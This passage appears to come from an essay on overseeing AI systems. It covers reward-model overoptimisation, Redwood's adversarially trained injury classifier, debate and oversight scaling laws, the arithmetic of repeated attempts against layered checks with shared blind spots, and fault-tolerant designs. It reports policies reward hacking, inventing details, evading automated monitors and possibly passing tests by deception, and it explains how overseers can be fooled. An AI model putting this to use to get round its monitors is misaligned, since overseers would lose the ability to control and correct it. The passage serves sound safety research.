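Having a more trustworthy judge check some answers may also help. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares reward models to regulators that reward things they can't verify. Policies trained with one reward model learned to invent specific details, while those trained with another learned to deflect. The researchers audited some of the answers and penalised the policy for bad ones. When the expected penalty was the same, frequent audits with small penalties improved the answers, but rare audits with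 large penalties had little effect. Two generic fixes, penalising length and combining reward models from different families, gave worse answers than no audit.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from experiments in simple grid worlds that reward hacking is a structural consequence of having capable models optimise an imperfect objective.

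### Redwood's injury classifier

These experiments measured average quality. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, instead tried to build an overseer that would almost never miss a serious failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt.

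They trained a first classifier on fan fiction that contractors had labelled, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those passages to produce thousands more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate of injury.

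Attackers then needed about twice as long to find a failure.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. A new test set of 100,033 passages contained 2,447 with injuries, and the first and final classifiers each missed two of them. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a fairly large improvement.

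The low miss rate came mostly from a very strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any passage with a predicted chance of injury above 0.18%, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one.

Daniel Ziegler, the project's first-named author, soon took a more critical view in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, writing as dmz (2022). He said the team had fallen well short of its goal and regretted the positive tone of its original announcement. After publication, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes and found that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of injury to a passage in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly.

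Ziegler suggested several reasons. The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks, and the team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones like the exploding eyes. He also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. Given these mistakes, he thought the project hadn't shown the goal to be unreachable either.

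Critics writing anonymously as Omega on the Effective Altruism Forum called Redwood's failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to defend image classifiers, and most had limited the attacker to tiny changes, whereas Redwood let attackers write anything. The critics argued that reviewing the literature more thoroughly and talking to robustness researchers would probably have saved considerable time and money.

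Others thought image defences were the wrong comparison. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed with a commenter that the better one was research in which people look for text that a model misjudges, so that developers can train on it. He named two main examples, both from Meta. Thomas could fool one of Meta's models by hand in about ten minutes but needed Redwood's tool to fool the injury classifier.

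Unlike a pixel attack, which can change an image without changing what a person sees, an attack on Redwood's text classifier had to be a story that people would agree described an injury. The classifier sometimes missed the injury because it didn't understand the story, and a larger model might understand it. Ziegler concluded that future projects should study harms that only a capable model can cause, since a model that understands the harm could also learn to avoid it.

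The critics wrote after Redwood had admitted falling short, so they were explaining a known result rather than predicting it. Most very ambitious projects fail, so one failure is weak evidence for their explanation. The comparison Thomas preferred had only a short history, so it also offers little basis for a forecast. Later work on jailbreaks partly supports both sides. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers made attacks on text models take far longer, but experts still found ways through.

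### Debate and the widening gap in ability

Redwood's contractors could recognise an injury, but as AI systems take on harder work, people may no longer be able to tell whether an output is good. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. One proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described in 2018. Two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

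Debate has helped in experiments. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about texts they could not read in full. Participants answered 88% correctly after watching two models debate, compared with 60% without the debate.

Joshua Engels and colleagues asked in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) what happens as the system pulls ahead of its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and rated both players on the Elo scale from chess. If the stronger player leads by $\Delta$ points, the weaker one wins with probability

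$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points leaves the weaker player a 9% chance. But a large lead in general ability may become a small one in a game that favours the overseer. The team estimated this relationship for four games. They also allowed a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

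| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about spotting liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

Debate did best but still failed about half the time. These figures are also averages over games between existing models. A system trained against one particular overseer might do better against that overseer than its general ability suggests, just as Go programs trained specifically against KataGo beat it even though amateurs could beat those programs.

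Some theoretical work on debate offers a worst-case argument. A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can present an argument so complicated that finding its flaw would take an impractical amount of computation. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this by designing a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

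Like other guarantees for debate, this one relies on a judge who decides simple questions correctly. If the judge is a learned model, a debater may be able to phrase a simple question so that the judge gets it wrong. The proof limits the judge's task to simple questions, but the judge still has to be robust on them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises a similar concern about scalable oversight in general. These methods may stop a system from tricking a person, but they don't protect against outputs that fool both the person and the helper models.

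### Repeated attempts and layered checks

An overseer with a low failure rate may still fail eventually, because a system in training or in use produces so many outputs. If each bad output gets through with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ gets through is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over a million attempts, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Redwood's classifier missed two injuries in about 100,000 ordinary passages, a rate of about 20 in a million, even with nobody trying to fool it.

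Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who submits the same rejected output 100 times may get the same answer each time, so the formula can overstate the danger. But a policy in training learns which outputs score well and produces more like them, so its later attempts are more likely to succeed than its early ones.

Developers can add more checks. If three independent checks each miss 10% of bad outputs, only 0.1% get past all three. But checks built from similar models tend to share blind spots. Suppose each of $k$ checks misses a share $m$ of bad outputs, and a share $c$ of bad outputs gets past all of them because of a common weakness. If the other misses are independent, the total share that gets through is

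$$P=c+(1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^k$$

The table uses three checks that each miss 10%.

| Bad outputs in the shared blind spot | Chance that one bad output passes all three checks | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 66% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 99.4% |

If the three checks share a blind spot covering just 1% of bad outputs, together they miss about 1% of bad outputs, the same failure rate as in the earlier example. A fourth check with the same blind spot would hardly help. Training makes this worse, because the bad outputs in the blind spot are the ones that keep earning a reward.

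Developers should choose checks that fail for different reasons, such as a language model, a person and a conventional program that runs the code. Interpretability tools could add another kind of evidence, as long as nobody trains the system to satisfy them. Using models from different companies may not be enough, since combining different families of reward models gave a poor result. Language models have also evaded automated monitors in several experiments.

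### Avoiding the problem or tolerating faults

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advised alignment researchers to make sure that solving adversarial examples is not part of the problem they choose, "because if it is, you're going to lose." He said there were many ways to do this but didn't describe any.

Researchers can still apply his advice to any oversight proposal by asking whether its safety depends on a learned model correctly judging every output the overseen system could produce. If it does, the proposal includes a version of the adversarial-example problem, probably a harder one, since the system can write anything. Ordinary RLHF has this weakness if the developer keeps training indefinitely.

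Developers can make the task easier by restricting the search, commonly by penalising the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty acts like the limit on pixel changes, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping training early. A policy that must stay close to its original behaviour also can't improve much.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI accepts that the components will have faults and looks for alignment methods that still work. Its reasoning starts from a pessimistic, subjective forecast that gives a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before "transformative" AI (AI that would profoundly change society) arrives, 45% that they solve it afterwards and 35% that they never do. The standard is lenient, since robustness counts as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system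 to cause a catastrophe. On these numbers, there is an 80% chance that developers will have to align transformative AI using overseers that it or someone else could exploit.

The paper also argues that robustness research already gets a lot of attention and has made modest progress, while few people work on fault tolerance. An extra researcher might therefore achieve more by working on fault tolerance. That is plausible, but a lack of attention doesn't show that a problem is tractable, and the paper acknowledges that the approach needs further work.

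Iterated distillation and amplification is an existing proposal that shows what tolerance could involve. A model that has learned by imitation tackles a hard question by giving simpler ones to copies of itself. Another model then learns to imitate the combined result, and the process repeats. The first model has an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse its copies, so the process steers away from their weaknesses, whereas reinforcement learning steers towards them. But if a copy gives a corrupted answer, the error can spread to every later answer that depends on it.

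Fault tolerance and Carlini's advice lead to similar designs because both favour methods that give a system less opportunity or incentive to exploit its overseer. Both approaches would fail if every method strong enough to supervise a superhuman system also gave that system a reason to look for the overseer's mistakes. Nobody has shown that this is true, but there is also no demonstrated fault-tolerant method at that level.

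### Where oversight is easier

Most research on defending image models assumes that the attacker can see the whole model and try as many inputs as they like. A developer doesn't have to give an AI system either advantage.

The developer can keep the overseer's parameters and tests private, but this helps less during training, because the policy learns from the score of every answer it gives. In an early study by Biggio and colleagues, attackers needed only 100 sample files to build a working copy of a hidden detector, and a policy may receive millions of scores.

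Keeping tests private helps more when they serve as a final check and play no part in training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that the system would know little about the tests and couldn't learn to pass them by trial and error. A system that understood its situation and had long-term goals might still try to pass them by deception. As with interpretability tools, the check loses value if developers keep adjusting training until the system passes.

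Limiting attempts also works better than it would for a published image classifier, which anyone can download and attack without limit. If a system fails on 1% of attempts, cutting the number of independent attempts from 100 to 10 lowers the chance of at least one failure from 63% to just under 10%. A company can limit attempts by suspending a suspicious user, and a developer can do so by ending training when audits show that real quality has stopped rising.

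An overseer can also reject outputs when it is in doubt. An image classifier has to name the object in every photograph, but Redwood's filter could discard a quarter of the harmless sentences with almost no loss of quality. This works when the system can easily try again or a person can review the rejected cases. It works less well for an assistant that has to finish a particular task, because each false alarm takes up someone's time.

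Developers can update an overseer after it fails, whereas a published image defence stays fixed while attackers respond to it. Retraining reward models has reduced over-optimisation. In Go, though, updated programs learned to beat the known opponents and then lost to new ones, so updates may only keep pace with attacks.

Updating an overseer after it fails is also too late for the failures that Ziegler and colleagues had in mind, where a single miss could be catastrophic. Developers need a good estimate of how often the overseer misses such failures before they rely on it. Redwood labelled 100,033 passages and still couldn't tell whether its training had lowered the miss rate on ordinary text.
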